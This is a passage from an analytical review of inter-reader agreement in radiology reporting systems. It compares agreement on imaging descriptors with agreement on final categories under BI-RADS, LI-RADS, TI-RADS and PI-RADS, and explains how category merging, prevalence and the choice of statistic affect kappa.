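On ultrasound, readers record a mass's shape and margin, and also its orientation (whether it lies parallel to the skin), its boundary with the surrounding tissue, its echo pattern (how bright or dark it looks) and its posterior features (whether the tissue behind it looks unusually bright or dark). Park and colleagues gave four radiologists still images of 314 lesions. In *Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS) US lexicon* (2007), another Korean study, two radiologists read 60 scans. In *Interobserver and Intraobserver Agreement of Sonographic BIRADS Lexicon* (Elverici, Zengin and colleagues, 2013), two radiologists with 10 and 14 years of experience read 245 lesions that were too small to feel.

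Other studies cover newer techniques. Zarcaro and colleagues tested contrast-enhanced mammography, in which an injected agent highlights tissue with a rich blood supply. *Diagnostic Utility of Automated Breast Volume Scan* (2025) reports agreement between two readers of automated ultrasound. In *Breast imaging reporting and data system (BI-RADS) lexicon for breast MRI* (2015), five radiologists judged 257 areas that stood out on MRI.

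| Study | Images | Readers | Cases | Statistic | Descriptors | Final category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berg and colleagues | Mammograms | 5 | 86 | Kappa | 0.28–0.75 | 0.37 |
| Lazarus and colleagues | Mammograms | 5 | 94 in all | Cohen's kappa | 0.18–0.50 | 0.28 |
| Lazarus and colleagues | Ultrasound | 5 | 94 in all | Cohen's kappa | 0.29–0.69 | 0.28 (same figure) |
| Park and colleagues | Ultrasound | 4 | 314 | Cohen's kappa | 0.32–0.61 | 0.49 |
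| *Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS) US lexicon* | Ultrasound | 2 | 60 | Kappa | 0.42–0.65 | 0.46 |
| Elverici and colleagues | Ultrasound | 2 | 245 | Kappa | 0.33–0.66 | 0.35 |
| Zarcaro and colleagues | Contrast-enhanced mammograms | 3 | 462 | Fleiss' kappa | 0.25–0.66 | 0.36 |
| *Diagnostic Utility of Automated Breast Volume Scan* | Automated ultrasound | 2 | 108 | Kappa | 0.72–0.95 | 0.83 |
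| *Breast imaging reporting and data system (BI-RADS) lexicon for breast MRI* | MRI | 5 | 257 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.43–0.71 | 0.71 |

In every row but the last, agreement on the final category is within the range for the descriptors or just below it, usually in the lower half. Six of the eight descriptors in Berg and colleagues' study had a higher kappa than the category, as did five of six in Elverici and colleagues' study and ten of eleven in Zarcaro and colleagues'. The two readers of automated ultrasound agreed far more than the readers in the other studies, but their agreement was still higher on seven of nine descriptors than on the category.

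In a larger set of readings, agreement was also higher on a simpler intermediate judgement, whether there was anything to report, than on the final assessment category. Two radiologists separately read 2,616 examinations from a San Francisco screening program. For women with cancer, kappa was 0.54 for the presence of a finding and 0.46 for the category. For women without cancer, it was 0.62 and 0.56.

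The order of agreement between the final category and the descriptors is less consistent in ultrasound. Elverici and colleagues compared their results with those of five earlier studies, including those by Lazarus and colleagues and Park and colleagues. The category's kappa was lower than those of all six descriptors in two of the five, in the middle in two others, and higher than four of the six in one. In two later ultrasound studies, the category had the highest kappa, at 0.70 against 0.55 to 0.67 for the descriptors in 2018, and at 0.76 against 0.35 to 0.68 in a 2020 study that compared two ways of moving the probe across the breast.

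MRI is the clearest exception, but only for masses. The five readers' alpha was 0.80 for the category of a mass and between 0.45 and 0.55 for its shape, margin and internal enhancement. For areas of enhancement that didn't form a mass, alpha for the category was only 0.38, lower than for either descriptor. If alpha gave partial credit for near misses on the categories but not on the descriptors, the comparison would favor the categories, but that wouldn't explain why alpha for the category was so much higher for masses than for other lesions.

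The range of descriptor kappas also depends on which findings researchers include. Lee, Wisner and colleagues (2017), in *Inter-reader Variability in the Use of BI-RADS Descriptors for Suspicious Findings*, asked ten academic radiologists at five centers which suspicious findings were present on 250 mammograms. Kappa was 0.82 for calcifications and 0.67 for masses, but only 0.28 for architectural distortion (tissue pulled out of its normal pattern) and 0.09 for an asymmetry visible in one view. A kappa of 0.4 for the final category would be lower than the first two values but higher than the other two.

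Going by most of these figures, experts agree more on the descriptors, which are intermediate judgements, than on the final category. But the final category usually has more options than a descriptor does, and this could account for its low kappa.

### How merging categories changes kappa

Elverici and colleagues' readers chose among five final categories (3, 4A, 4B, 4C and 5). The researchers also calculated kappa for individual categories, based on whether each reader had chosen that category. Readers agreed moderately well on whether a lesion belonged in category 4 (kappa 0.47), but less on how suspicious it was within that category (0.34 for 4A, 0.22 for 4B and 0.33 for 4C).

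Overall kappa is a weighted average of the kappas for the separate categories. If the researchers had used category 4 undivided throughout, the overall figure would therefore have been somewhere between 0.42, the kappa for category 3, and 0.65, the kappa for category 5. With the subcategories, it was 0.35. Sorting all the judgements in the study by the number of options gives:

| Judgement | Options | Kappa |
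|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 2 | 0.66 |
| Boundary | 2 | 0.56 |
| Shape | 3 | 0.45 |
| Final category, with category 4 undivided | 3 | Between 0.42 and 0.65 |
| Posterior features | 4 | 0.54 |
| Echo pattern | 5 | 0.41 |
| Final category, with subcategories | 5 | 0.35 |
| Margin | 5 | 0.33 |

With five options, the final category has almost the same kappa as margin (95% confidence intervals 0.29 to 0.41 for the category and 0.29 to 0.40 for margin). With three options, readers agree on the category about as well as they do on shape, or better. This is probably the fairest comparison in the breast studies, because the readers, lesions and statistic are the same throughout, and it shows no clear difference between agreement on the descriptors and agreement on the final category.

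Merging categories also improves agreement on descriptors. Elverici and colleagues compare six ultrasound studies, and in five of them the kappa for the margin was between 0.32 and 0.40. It was 0.67 in the sixth, led by Berg in 2006, where readers only had to say whether the margin was sharp. Elverici and colleagues add that confusing the four types of margin that aren't sharp with one another need not affect the final category, because all four count as suspicious.

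Other studies also found higher agreement on the final assessment when raters' answers were divided into fewer categories. *Interobserver agreement on the interpretation of automated whole breast ultrasonography* (2014) reports a kappa of 0.40 with the subcategories and 0.51 without them. When 21 radiologists in Catalonia read 100 screening mammograms, kappa was 0.37 for six categories and 0.53 for whether the woman needed further assessment. Kappa for the six categories rose to 0.58 with quadratic weights, because many of the disagreements were between neighboring categories.

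But merging categories can also lower kappa if the dividing line runs through the cases that readers find hardest. Park and colleagues' readers had a kappa of 0.49 for categories 2, 3, 4 and 5 as four separate categories, but only 0.33 for the choice between follow-up (2 or 3) and biopsy (4 or 5). Kappa was higher at the two ends of the scale (0.66 for category 2 and 0.54 for category 5) than for categories 3 and 4, on either side of the line (0.26 and 0.30).

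The true drop may be smaller, because the paper gives the four-category kappa as 0.49 in the results, 0.51 in the abstract and 0.40 in the discussion. The 0.40 fits best with the paper's other figures, because the radiologist who originally assessed the lesions placed 262 of the 314 in categories 3 and 4, so the low kappas for those two categories should have the most weight in the average.

Different thresholds for biopsy explain much of the disagreement. All four readers caught at least 96% of the cancers, but they cleared from 8% to 43% of the benign lesions, so one reader would have sent about 69% of the lesions for biopsy and another about 94%. Even if these two had ranked the lesions in the same order of suspicion, their kappa for the choice between follow-up and biopsy could not have been much above 0.25.

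Berg and colleagues also grouped the categories by whether they called for follow-up or for immediate action (further tests or biopsy). All five readers agreed on only 47 of 86 lesions, or 55%. This figure understates how often pairs of readers agreed, because a single dissenter breaks unanimity. In a four-to-one split, six of the ten possible pairs still agree, and in a three-to-two split, four do. Averaged over all pairs, two readers therefore agreed on between 73% and 82% of lesions.

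Readers can recommend a different next step from the one that usually follows a category, but in the study of 60 ultrasound scans, kappa was similar for the category (0.46) and the management recommendation (0.49).

Merging fine categories can discard useful information, even when readers agree poorly on which category applies. Lazarus and colleagues' readers had a kappa of only 0.28, but the lesions they put in higher categories were much more likely to be cancer. Across all five readers, 6% of the lesions in 4A were malignant, compared with 15% in 4B, 53% in 4C and 91% in category 5. A single category 4 would have combined lesions with a 6% risk and lesions with a risk over 50%.

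The latest edition of BI-RADS changes the number of options for both descriptors and the final assessment. For mammograms, it drops the "microlobulated" margin and adds a fourth shape, and the American College of Radiology's list of changes (2025) shows that "coarse" calcifications now include two types that used to be named separately. Dropping terms should raise kappa if readers often confused them. MRI readers can now officially divide category 4 into three. Judging by the evidence from ultrasound, this will probably lower kappa for the MRI assessment category, even if radiologists judge the scans exactly as before. Minichetti and colleagues consider the new edition's effect on practice still uncertain.

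### Rare findings and the choice of cases

Prevalence also affects the comparison. Zarcaro and colleagues' three readers had higher kappas for the types that were more common in the original readings of the 462 lesions. Kappa was 0.79 for no enhancement (185 lesions), 0.73 for a mass (150), 0.54 for non-mass enhancement (90) and 0.32 for an enhancing asymmetry (37).

The prevalence effect accounts for only part of this decline. Suppose two readers each judge 95% of lesions correctly, whether or not the type in question is present, and make independent errors. Their kappa would be 0.80 for a type that makes up 40% of the lesions, as "no enhancement" does, and 0.56 for one that makes up 8%, as asymmetries do. The actual fall was about twice as large, so asymmetries must also have been harder to recognize. Zarcaro and colleagues point out that the term was new to the readers and easily confused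 with a similar one for ordinary mammograms.

In the most extreme case, kappa was zero for non-mass enhancement in "multiple regions", a label that only two readers used, each for a different case. Rare findings like this lower the bottom of the kappa range for descriptors, so the final category can have a higher kappa than the lowest descriptors without being any easier to judge. The number of options usually has the opposite effect, lowering agreement on the final category relative to the descriptors.

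Readers probably agree less on the middle categories because those lesions are harder to place, which is a likelier explanation than prevalence. About half of Park and colleagues' lesions were originally in category 4 and only seven were in category 2. The prevalence effect alone would give category 4 the higher kappa, but its kappa was 0.30 and category 2's was 0.66. Seven lesions are too few for a precise estimate, however, and the readers may have distributed the lesions across the categories differently.

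The choice of cases matters more. Most of the ultrasound studies used only lesions sent for biopsy, which left out nearly all the normal and plainly benign cases on which readers would easily have agreed. Elverici and colleagues' readers knew how the cases had been chosen and, according to the paper, judged more cautiously because of it. In Berg's 2006 ultrasound study, by contrast, 42 of 88 cases were in category 1 or 2, and only five were in category 4 or 5. Elverici and colleagues attribute that study's kappa of 0.52 for the final category to this mix.

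Leaving out easy cases probably lowers kappa more for the assessment category than for most descriptors. Lesions that all looked suspicious enough for a biopsy will look similarly suspicious, but they can still differ in orientation or echo pattern. The category kappas of 0.28 to 0.49 from such studies may therefore understate how well radiologists agree in an ordinary clinic. But including healthy women doesn't guarantee a high kappa. The Catalan mammograms came from routine screening, and 87 of the 100 women had no cancer, yet kappa for the six categories was 0.37.

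### Readers compared with themselves

Two readers can disagree because each is inconsistent from day to day, or because they consistently judge images differently from each other. To tell these apart, researchers ask readers to judge the same images again later, after two months in the study by Elverici and colleagues. For the final categories, kappa between a reader's two assessments was 0.64 for one radiologist and 0.83 for the other, compared with 0.35 between the two radiologists. For the margin, kappa was 0.71 and 0.83 within readers and 0.33 between them.

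Spearman's correction for attenuation gives a rough idea of how much of this disagreement is inconsistency. If the two radiologists differed only through random variation, their kappa for the final category would be about √(0.64 × 0.83), or 0.73. The actual kappa was less than half of that, so most of the disagreement must come from stable differences in how they judge. The same calculation gives 0.77 for the margin, where the actual kappa was 0.33, and 0.89 for orientation, where it was 0.66. Orientation has only two options and is easy to see, which leaves less room for personal standards.

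The Catalan radiologists reread their mammograms after six months, in a different order. Their kappa was 0.53 with themselves and 0.37 with one another, so individual inconsistency accounted for more of the disagreement than it did in Elverici and colleagues' study. Shorter gaps between readings may make readers seem more consistent than they are if they remember some of the images.

In every study that repeated its readings, readers agreed with themselves more than with each other, though some of the figures are uncertain. Berg and colleagues' readers had an average kappa of 0.60 with themselves for the final category, against 0.37 with each other, but they repeated only 13 mammograms and individual results ranged from 0.35 to 1. One of Park and colleagues' readers reassessed all 314 lesions after a month. The kappa for the category was 0.74 in the paper's results and 0.65 in its abstract.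 In the study of 60 scans, readers' agreement with their own earlier categories and management plans ranged from 0.65 to 0.83.

Park and colleagues suggest that each radiologist has personal cut-off points for choosing one term over another. Experience doesn't seem to remove these differences. In Lee and colleagues' study, radiologists with ten or more years of practice agreed no better than those with less.

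Differences in standards can change how many unnecessary biopsies readers recommend, even when the readers seem equally skilled. In the study by Zarcaro and colleagues, the three readers caught similar shares of the cancers, between 88% and 91%, but correctly cleared 67%, 80% and 52% of the 302 benign lesions. One reader would therefore have recommended about 60 unnecessary biopsies and another about 145. Zarcaro and colleagues nevertheless argue that poor agreement on the category didn't affect diagnosis, because it reflected different thresholds for categories that lead to similar care.

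Averaging repeated readings by the same reader would remove some random variation but leave that reader's threshold in place. The same would apply to step labels, so a team that checks its labels by giving the same traces to the same rater twice is likely to overestimate how well another rater would agree with those labels.

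## Liver, thyroid and prostate imaging: categories computed from recorded features

For many liver lesions, a published table converts the features a radiologist records into a category, whereas breast radiologists weigh their descriptors and choose the category themselves. Two readers who record the same liver features and apply the table correctly will reach the same category, so disagreement about the category should come mostly from disagreement about the features.

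The table is part of LI-RADS, the Liver Imaging Reporting and Data System, which the American College of Radiology introduced in 2011 and modeled on BI-RADS. Radiologists use it for people at high risk of hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver. Most of these people have cirrhosis or chronic hepatitis B. Kulkarni, Kruse and colleagues (2025), in *Current State of Evidence for Use of MRI in LI‐RADS*, explain that a patient whose lesion reaches the category for definite cancer can be treated without a biopsy, so the treatment decision depends heavily on how readers record the features.

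### How the table works

A CT or MRI scanner takes images at several points as an injected contrast agent passes through the patient's liver. Readers look for five major features. Arterial phase hyperenhancement means that the lesion is brighter than the surrounding liver in the early images, when the agent arrives through the arteries (a bright rim alone doesn't count). Washout means that the lesion later turns darker than the surrounding liver. A capsule is a smooth bright rim in the later images. Size is the lesion's largest diameter, and threshold growth is an increase of at least 50% in that diameter within six months.

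The 2018 version combines them as follows:

| Washout, capsule and growth | No arterial enhancement, under 20 mm | No arterial enhancement, 20 mm or more | Arterial enhancement, under 10 mm | Arterial enhancement, 10–19 mm | Arterial enhancement, 20 mm or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None present | LR-3 | LR-3 | LR-3 | LR-3 | LR-4 |
| One present | LR-3 | LR-4 | LR-4 | LR-4 if capsule, otherwise LR-5 | LR-5 |
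| Two or more present | LR-4 | LR-4 | LR-4 | LR-5 | LR-5 |

LR-3 means an intermediate probability of hepatocellular carcinoma, LR-4 means probable hepatocellular carcinoma and LR-5 means definite hepatocellular carcinoma. On MRI, 31% or 38% of LR-3 lesions turn out to be this cancer, depending on the contrast agent, compared with 64% or 77% of LR-4 lesions and 95% or 96% of LR-5 lesions.

*A Multicenter Assessment of Interreader Reliability of LI-RADS Version 2018* (Hong, Chernyak and Choi, 2023) shows the scan of a 61-year-old woman with cirrhosis and a 31-millimeter lesion. The lesion was bright in the arterial phase, which puts it on the right-hand side of the table, and its size puts it in the last column. It also had washout and a capsule, which put it in the bottom row, so the category is LR-5. A reader who missed the capsule would still have reached LR-5, because one additional feature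 is enough for a lesion of this size. A reader who missed the arterial enhancement would have used the second column and reached LR-4.

The radiologist who first reported the scan and both readers in the study put this lesion in LR-5. They disagreed about a 21-millimeter lesion in a 56-year-old man. The original radiologist recorded arterial enhancement and washout, which gives LR-5. One study reader thought the lesion looked like a target, with a rim that differed from its center, and chose LR-M, the category for lesions that are probably malignant but not specifically hepatocellular carcinoma. The other saw none of the major features and chose LR-2, probably benign. Surgeons removed the lesion, and it was hepatocellular carcinoma. The three readings would normally have led to treatment, a biopsy and continued monitoring, respectively.

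Readers assign some LI-RADS categories without using the table. They recognize LR-1 (definitely benign) and LR-2 mostly by a familiar pattern, and a single target-like feature is enough for LR-M. They may also use any of 21 optional ancillary features to move a lesion up or down by one category. Kulkarni and colleagues describe a lesion that had arterial enhancement but no washout or capsule, which made it LR-3. It was dark in a late MRI phase, which suggested malignancy and could have raised it to LR-4. But it stayed in LR-3 because it had not grown in more than three years, which suggested it was benign.

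Two further rules apply when a reader is unsure. A reader who can't tell whether a major feature is present records it as absent. A reader who can't decide between two categories picks the one that expresses less certainty, usually the one closer to LR-3.

### Thirteen studies of the same readers

*Interreader Reliability of LI-RADS Version 2014 Algorithm and Imaging Features* (Fowler, Tang and Santillan, 2018) had the most readers of these studies. In it, 113 radiologists read still images of 380 lesions, with about 11 readers per lesion. In the study by Hong and colleagues, 43 readers could scroll through the complete scans of 484 patients, with two readers per patient. *LI-RADS* (Müller, Jorg and colleagues, 2025) compared conventional CT, MRI and photon-counting CT, a newer kind of CT that produces sharper images, by having three radiologists read the scans of 68 lesions.

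The other ten studies in the table below are smaller, and each is identified by its lead researcher. Fowler and colleagues summarize those led by Davenport, Barth, Ehman, Sofue and Bashir. Kang, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Inter-reader reliability of CT Liver Imaging Reporting and Data System*, list those led by Alhasan, Basha, Chernyak, Kim and Ludwig. The kappa for the category in Davenport's study comes from Singh, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic accuracy and inter-reader reliability*. The visual features are arterial enhancement, washout and capsule, or whichever of these a study reported.

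| Study | Images | Readers | Lesions | Visual features | Category | Category compared with features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basha | CT | 2 | 247 | 0.55–0.62 | 0.90 | Higher |
| Kim | CT | 2 | 112 | 0.45–0.48 | 0.66 | Higher |
| Sofue | MRI | 2 | 111 | 0.70–0.75 | 0.82 | Higher |
| Müller and colleagues | CT | 3 | 68 | 0.66–0.72 | 0.85 | Higher |
| Müller and colleagues | MRI | 3 | 68 | 0.65–0.83 | 0.87 | Higher |
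| Hong and colleagues | CT and MRI | 43 | 484 | 0.50–0.65 | 0.68 | Higher |
| Alhasan | CT | 2 | 104 | 0.66–0.93 | 0.90 | Within range |
| Barth | MRI | 4 | 104 | 0.37–0.52 | 0.44 | Within range |
| Bashir | CT and MRI | 3 | 200 | 0.59–0.69 | 0.68 (LR-5 or not) | Within range |
| Ehman | CT and MRI | 2 | 184 | 0.22–0.74 | 0.59 | Within range |
| Chernyak | CT | 2 | 50 | 0.83–0.86 | 0.79 | Lower |
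| Davenport | MRI | 10 | 100 | 0.48–0.67 | 0.35 | Lower |
| Fowler and colleagues | CT and MRI | 113 | 380 | 0.84–0.87 | 0.70 | Lower |
| Ludwig | CT | 2 | 131 | 0.62–0.64 | 0.53 | Lower |

Raters agreed more on the category than on any visual feature in five studies, within the range of the features in four, and less than on any feature in four. Relative to the features, agreement on the category was somewhat higher than in the breast studies, but not consistently.

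In two meta-analyses, readers agreed about as much on individual features as on the final category. Kang and colleagues' analysis of 12 CT studies with 2,285 lesions found a pooled kappa of 0.69 for arterial enhancement, 0.67 for washout, 0.65 for capsule and 0.70 for the category. *Interreader Agreement of Liver Imaging Reporting and Data System on MRI* (2020) combined 15 studies and found 0.72, 0.69 and 0.66 for the same features and 0.70 for the category. The confidence intervals overlap almost completely. Results varied so much between studies, especially for the category, that these averages do little to predict how much any one group of readers would agree.

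Contrast-enhanced ultrasound has its own version of LI-RADS, where agreement is also not clearly higher for either the final category or the features that determine it. Kulkarni and colleagues describe a 2019 study of 1,366 patients in which kappa between pairs of the four readers ranged from 0.61 to 0.73 for the category, 0.65 to 0.83 for arterial enhancement and 0.58 to 0.71 for washout. In a later study with six readers, the range was 0.60 to 0.80 for the category and 0.54 to 0.94 for the major features.

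### The category often gets partial credit

The category's agreement score is higher partly because of the choice of statistic. Müller and colleagues report Fleiss' kappa for the visual features and an intraclass correlation for size, but don't name the coefficient for the category, which was almost certainly an intraclass correlation too. The standard formula for an intraclass correlation with three readers and 68 lesions gives almost exactly the paper's 95% confidence intervals for the category, which are 0.79 to 0.90 on CT and 0.81 to 0.91 on MRI.

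Like weighted kappa, an intraclass correlation gives partial credit for near misses. This can raise measured agreement only for the category, because a visual feature is either present or absent. In Singh and colleagues' study, three radiologists assigned categories to 50 lesions on MRI. Fleiss' kappa, which gives no partial credit, was 0.76, while quadratically weighted kappa for pairs of the same readers was between 0.90 and 0.96. A similar difference in Müller and colleagues' study would be enough to close the gap between agreement on the category and agreement on the features.

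A fairer test compares the features with a conclusion that is also a yes-or-no judgement. Hong and colleagues' study allows this because they used intraclass correlations throughout:

| Judgement | Options | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Category, with some merged | 4, in order | 0.68 |
| Arterial enhancement | 2 | 0.65 |
| Probably or definitely malignant | 2 | 0.63 |
| LR-5 | 2 | 0.58 |
| Washout | 2 | 0.53 |
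| Capsule | 2 | 0.50 |
| LR-M | 2 | 0.46 |

Readers agreed more on the four-level category than on any major feature. They agreed less on malignancy and LR-5 than on arterial enhancement, but more than on the other two features. (The 2025 review by Kulkarni and colleagues mistakenly describes the four-level figure, 0.68, as agreement on two-way categories.) In Bashir's study, kappa was 0.68 for the choice between LR-5 and anything lower, 0.69 for washout and 0.59 for capsule. These are probably the best comparisons in the liver studies, and in both, readers agreed on the conclusion about as well as on the features behind it.

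In *Man or machine?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2019), two radiologists read MRI scans of 229 nodules. For 32 of them (14%), one radiologist diagnosed definite hepatocellular carcinoma and the other did not. Kappa for this diagnosis was 0.65. At this level of agreement, many patients' treatment would still depend on which radiologist read their scan.

### Why the largest study found the opposite

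In Fowler and colleagues' study, agreement was much higher on arterial enhancement (0.87), washout (0.85) and capsule (0.84) than on the category (0.67 for CT and 0.73 for MRI), even though the category figures included partial credit for near misses.

The method of calculation may explain much of this. Fowler and colleagues used one statistical model for the category and a different type for the yes-or-no features. The second type usually assumes that each answer reflects a continuous impression, such as how bright the lesion looks to the reader, and measures agreement on those impressions. This gives a higher figure than agreement on the answers, because two readers with similar impressions can still give different answers. If Fowler and colleagues' figures are of this kind, 0.85 corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.65 for a feature that readers see in half of the lesions. That would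 be close to the meta-analyses' figures for the features and slightly below the category's 0.70.

The images probably also made the features easier to recognize. Members of the LI-RADS steering committee chose and labeled the slices and marked the lesion, so no reader could miss a feature by looking at the wrong slice or setting the contrast badly. Fowler and colleagues suggest that these choices, and a possible preference for textbook examples, made agreement on the features higher than in earlier studies. Hong and colleagues' readers had to find the features in complete scans and agreed on them far less (0.50 to 0.65), but agreement on the category was almost the same in the two studies.

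Even with prepared images, readers disagreed on some lesions. All of them chose LR-5 for one CT lesion. For another, LR-5 was again the most common choice but got only about a third of the votes, and the two experts who had classified that lesion beforehand had agreed on LR-M.

Merging categories didn't improve agreement. When Fowler and colleagues combined LR-4 with LR-5, the intraclass correlation fell from 0.70 to 0.65. As in breast imaging, readers often agree least in the middle of the scale. In Davenport's study, which had 20 lesions in each category, kappa was 0.54 for LR-1 and 0.62 for LR-5, but between 0.11 and 0.28 for LR-2, LR-3 and LR-4.

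### Measured size and visual features

Readers agree far more closely on a lesion's size than on anything they judge by eye. The pooled intraclass correlation for size was 0.99 on CT and 0.97 on MRI, and Müller and colleagues found 0.99 for both. The lowest value in the CT meta-analysis was 0.74, from Ludwig's study.

These figures make agreement on size look better than it is, because small differences barely lower an intraclass correlation. Two readers who measure the same lesion at 19 and 21 millimeters nearly agree, but their measurements are on different sides of the table's 20-millimeter threshold. If the lesion has arterial enhancement and no other major feature, the first reader will assign LR-3 and the second LR-4. How often this happens depends on how many lesions are close to 10 or 20 millimeters, which the correlation doesn't show.

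Readers can agree closely on a measurement but less on a yes-or-no judgment based on it, as with threshold growth. In Bashir's study, agreement was 0.99 for diameter but only 0.67 for threshold growth, about the same as for washout. Growth depends on two measurements, so errors in both affect it, and the reader then has to decide whether the change meets a fixed threshold. Threshold growth is also the major feature with the least data. Kulkarni and colleagues report that only 16% of MRI lesions and 22% of CT lesions in a large pooled database had any information on growth, since many of the original studies didn't include earlier scans.

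Fowler and colleagues gave readers measurements of size and growth, as did Jiang and colleagues. Singh and colleagues gave them size. Supplying measurements removes one source of disagreement, so radiologists who take their own may assign the same category a little less often.

Readers agree less on the ancillary features than on the major ones. In Hong and colleagues' study, agreement on the four ancillary features common enough to test ranged from 0.16 to 0.58. AuntMinnie's *LI-RADS CT/MRI liver malignancy features show high interreader agreement* reports on a meta-analysis of 47 studies, in which readers agreed more on ancillary features that suggest malignancy than on those that suggest a benign lesion. These disagreements have a limited effect on the final category, because no ancillary feature can raise a lesion from LR-4 to LR-5. Fowler and colleagues' readers used ancillary features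 to change the category on only 10% of their forms, and used the tie-breaking rule on 9%.

### Whether experience changes the answer

Kang and colleagues found a large effect of experience when they compared CT studies with one another. The pooled kappa for the category was 0.82 in studies whose readers averaged at least ten years of experience, and 0.45 in the others. They also compared studies in which all the readers were experienced with studies that included at least one inexperienced reader:

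| Readers | Arterial enhancement | Category |
|---|---|---|
| All experienced | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| At least one inexperienced | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Experienced readers agreed about equally well on the category and on arterial enhancement, while groups with an inexperienced reader agreed less on the category, possibly because beginners make mistakes with the table as well as with the features. But these comparisons are between small groups of studies, which also differed in their patients and scanners.

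Fowler and colleagues compared readers within a single study and found no such effect. Agreement on the category was 0.70 among both specialists in liver imaging and other readers, and familiarity with LI-RADS made no difference. Agreement on washout was higher among specialists (0.86, against 0.75 for other readers) and among readers who knew LI-RADS very well (0.92, against 0.82 for those less familiar with it). However, 99 of the 113 readers called themselves specialists, so the study is weak evidence about beginners. The readers also filled in a form that took them through the rules in order, which may have prevented mistakes that inexperienced readers would otherwise make.

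Even experts disagree a good deal. In Hong and colleagues' study, 39 of the 43 readers considered themselves experts. Agreement on the four-level category was 0.84 when the same reader scored a scan twice and 0.68 between different readers. Roughly half of the disagreement therefore comes from readers' inconsistency with themselves, and the rest from lasting differences in how they see or interpret the images. Hong and colleagues suggest that software could compute the category from the features a reader reports. This would prevent mistakes in applying the rules but not disagreements about whether a lesion shows washout.

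### Adding points for the thyroid

In ACR TI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's system for thyroid nodules, readers score five features on an ultrasound image and add up the points. The features are what the nodule is made of, how bright it is, its shape, its margin and any bright spots inside it. A total of 0 gives category TR1, 2 gives TR2, 3 gives TR3, 4 to 6 gives TR4, and 7 or more gives TR5, the most suspicious. Size doesn't affect the category, but it helps determine whether to recommend a biopsy. The system recommends one for a TR4 nodule of at least 15 millimeters and for a TR5 nodule of at least 10 millimeters.

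Suppose one reader records a 12-millimeter thyroid nodule as solid (2 points) and darker than the surrounding thyroid (2 points), with a smooth margin, no bright spots and a wider-than-tall shape (0 points each). The total of 4 puts it in category TR4, where a nodule of this size is too small for a biopsy. A second reader who calls the margin lobulated adds 2 points, but the total of 6 is still TR4. A third reader who calls the margin smooth but sees tiny bright dots adds 3 points to the original 4 and reaches TR5, so the patient has a biopsy. Disagreement about a feature therefore changes the category only when it moves the total across a boundary. Two readers can also reach the same total, and so the same category, from different features.

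### One dominant sequence for the prostate

PI-RADS, the system for prostate MRI, bases a lesion's category mainly on one type of image. Readers score the lesion from 1 to 5 on diffusion-weighted images, which show how freely water moves through the tissue, and again on T2-weighted images, which show its structure. In version 2.1, the diffusion score determines the category in the outer part of the gland, the peripheral zone, except that a lesion with a score of 3 moves up to category 4 if it takes up contrast agent early. In the transition zone, farther inside, the category depends mainly on the T2 score, but a high diffusion score can raise a 2 to a 3 or a 3 to a 4.

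If two readers both give a lesion in the peripheral zone a diffusion score of 4, they both put it in category 4, even if one gives it a T2 score of 2 and the other a 4. If one gives it a diffusion score of 3 and the other a 4, their categories will differ unless early enhancement raises the first reader's category to 4. The main difference between a score of 4 and a 5 is whether the lesion measures at least 15 millimeters.

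PI-RADS is less useful than LI-RADS for comparing intermediate judgements with conclusions. In the peripheral zone, the dominant score and the final category are nearly the same judgement, so agreement on one can't be very different from agreement on the other. TI-RADS is more like LI-RADS because no single feature determines the category, but it combines features by a different rule. The close match between agreement on features and agreement on the category in the liver studies therefore can't be assumed to hold for the thyroid, even if thyroid readers recognize individual features just as well.

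## Why combining judgements can raise or lower agreement

Two readers who agree on three-quarters of the features they record may agree on nearly all of their conclusions or on little more than half, depending on the rule that turns features into a conclusion and on which features the case really has. The rule's effect is easiest to see if we assume that all errors are independent, which isn't quite true of real readers. Under this assumption, a reader who misses one feature is no more likely to miss another, and one reader's mistake doesn't make the other's more likely.

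### When any one feature is enough

Under the LI-RADS table, a liver lesion of at least 20 millimeters with arterial enhancement is LR-5 if it has washout or a capsule, and LR-4 if it has neither (ignoring growth). Suppose a lesion has both features, and two readers independently see each feature with probability 0.85. They agree on each feature, by both seeing it or both missing it, 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time. A reader fails to reach LR-5 only by missing both features, which has probability 0.15² = 0.0225, so the readers agree on the category 0.9775² + 0.0225² = 95.6% of the time. Agreement on the category is higher because two readers can both choose LR-5 even if one sees only the washout and the other only the capsule.

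Now suppose the lesion has neither feature and each reader falsely sees each one with probability 0.15. The readers still agree on each feature 74.5% of the time. But falsely seeing either feature is enough for LR-5, so a reader gets the category right only by avoiding both mistakes, with probability 0.85² = 0.7225. Agreement on the category falls to 60%.

| Features the lesion has | Agreement on each feature | Chance that a reader chooses LR-5 | Agreement on the category |
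|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 74.5% | 97.8% | 95.6% |
| One | 74.5% | 87.3% | 77.8% |
| Neither | 74.5% | 27.8% | 59.9% |

If half the lesions in a study have both features and half have neither, kappa is 0.49 for each feature and 0.52 for the category, because the high agreement on one kind of lesion and the low agreement on the other nearly cancel out. The liver meta-analyses found a similar pattern, with almost the same pooled kappas for the features and the category, although the real table has more branches. A study of mostly textbook cancers would find much higher percent agreement on the category than on the features, even with the same readers and rule.

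A rule that required both features would reverse the last column. Readers would agree 95.6% of the time on lesions with neither feature and 59.9% on lesions with both.

### Adding up several features

In the thyroid system, readers add up points for five features. Adding helps because a reader's random errors partly cancel out. If the items are parallel, meaning that they all measure the same thing equally well, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the total:

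reliability of the total = *k*ρ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

Here *k* is the number of items and ρ is the reliability of each one. With two items, this is the formula neuroscientists use to adjust the correlation between half-sets of brain scans. If five items each have a reliability of 0.4, their total has a reliability of 2/2.6, or 0.77.

Suppose each item has a variance of 1, with 0.4 from real differences between cases and 0.6 from error. The real differences are the same in every item, so adding five items multiplies their variance by 25, to 10. The errors are independent, so adding five items multiplies their variance by only 5, to 3. The reliable share of the variance therefore rises from 0.4 for one item to 10/13, or about 0.77, for the total.

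The features of a thyroid nodule aren't parallel in this sense, because shape and brightness are different properties. If the true values of the five features were uncorrelated, the variance of their sum would also be only five times that of a single feature, and the total would be no more reliable than a single item, at 0.4. If the true values had a correlation of 0.3 with one another, the total's reliability would be 0.59. Adding up points therefore improves agreement most when the features are largely redundant.

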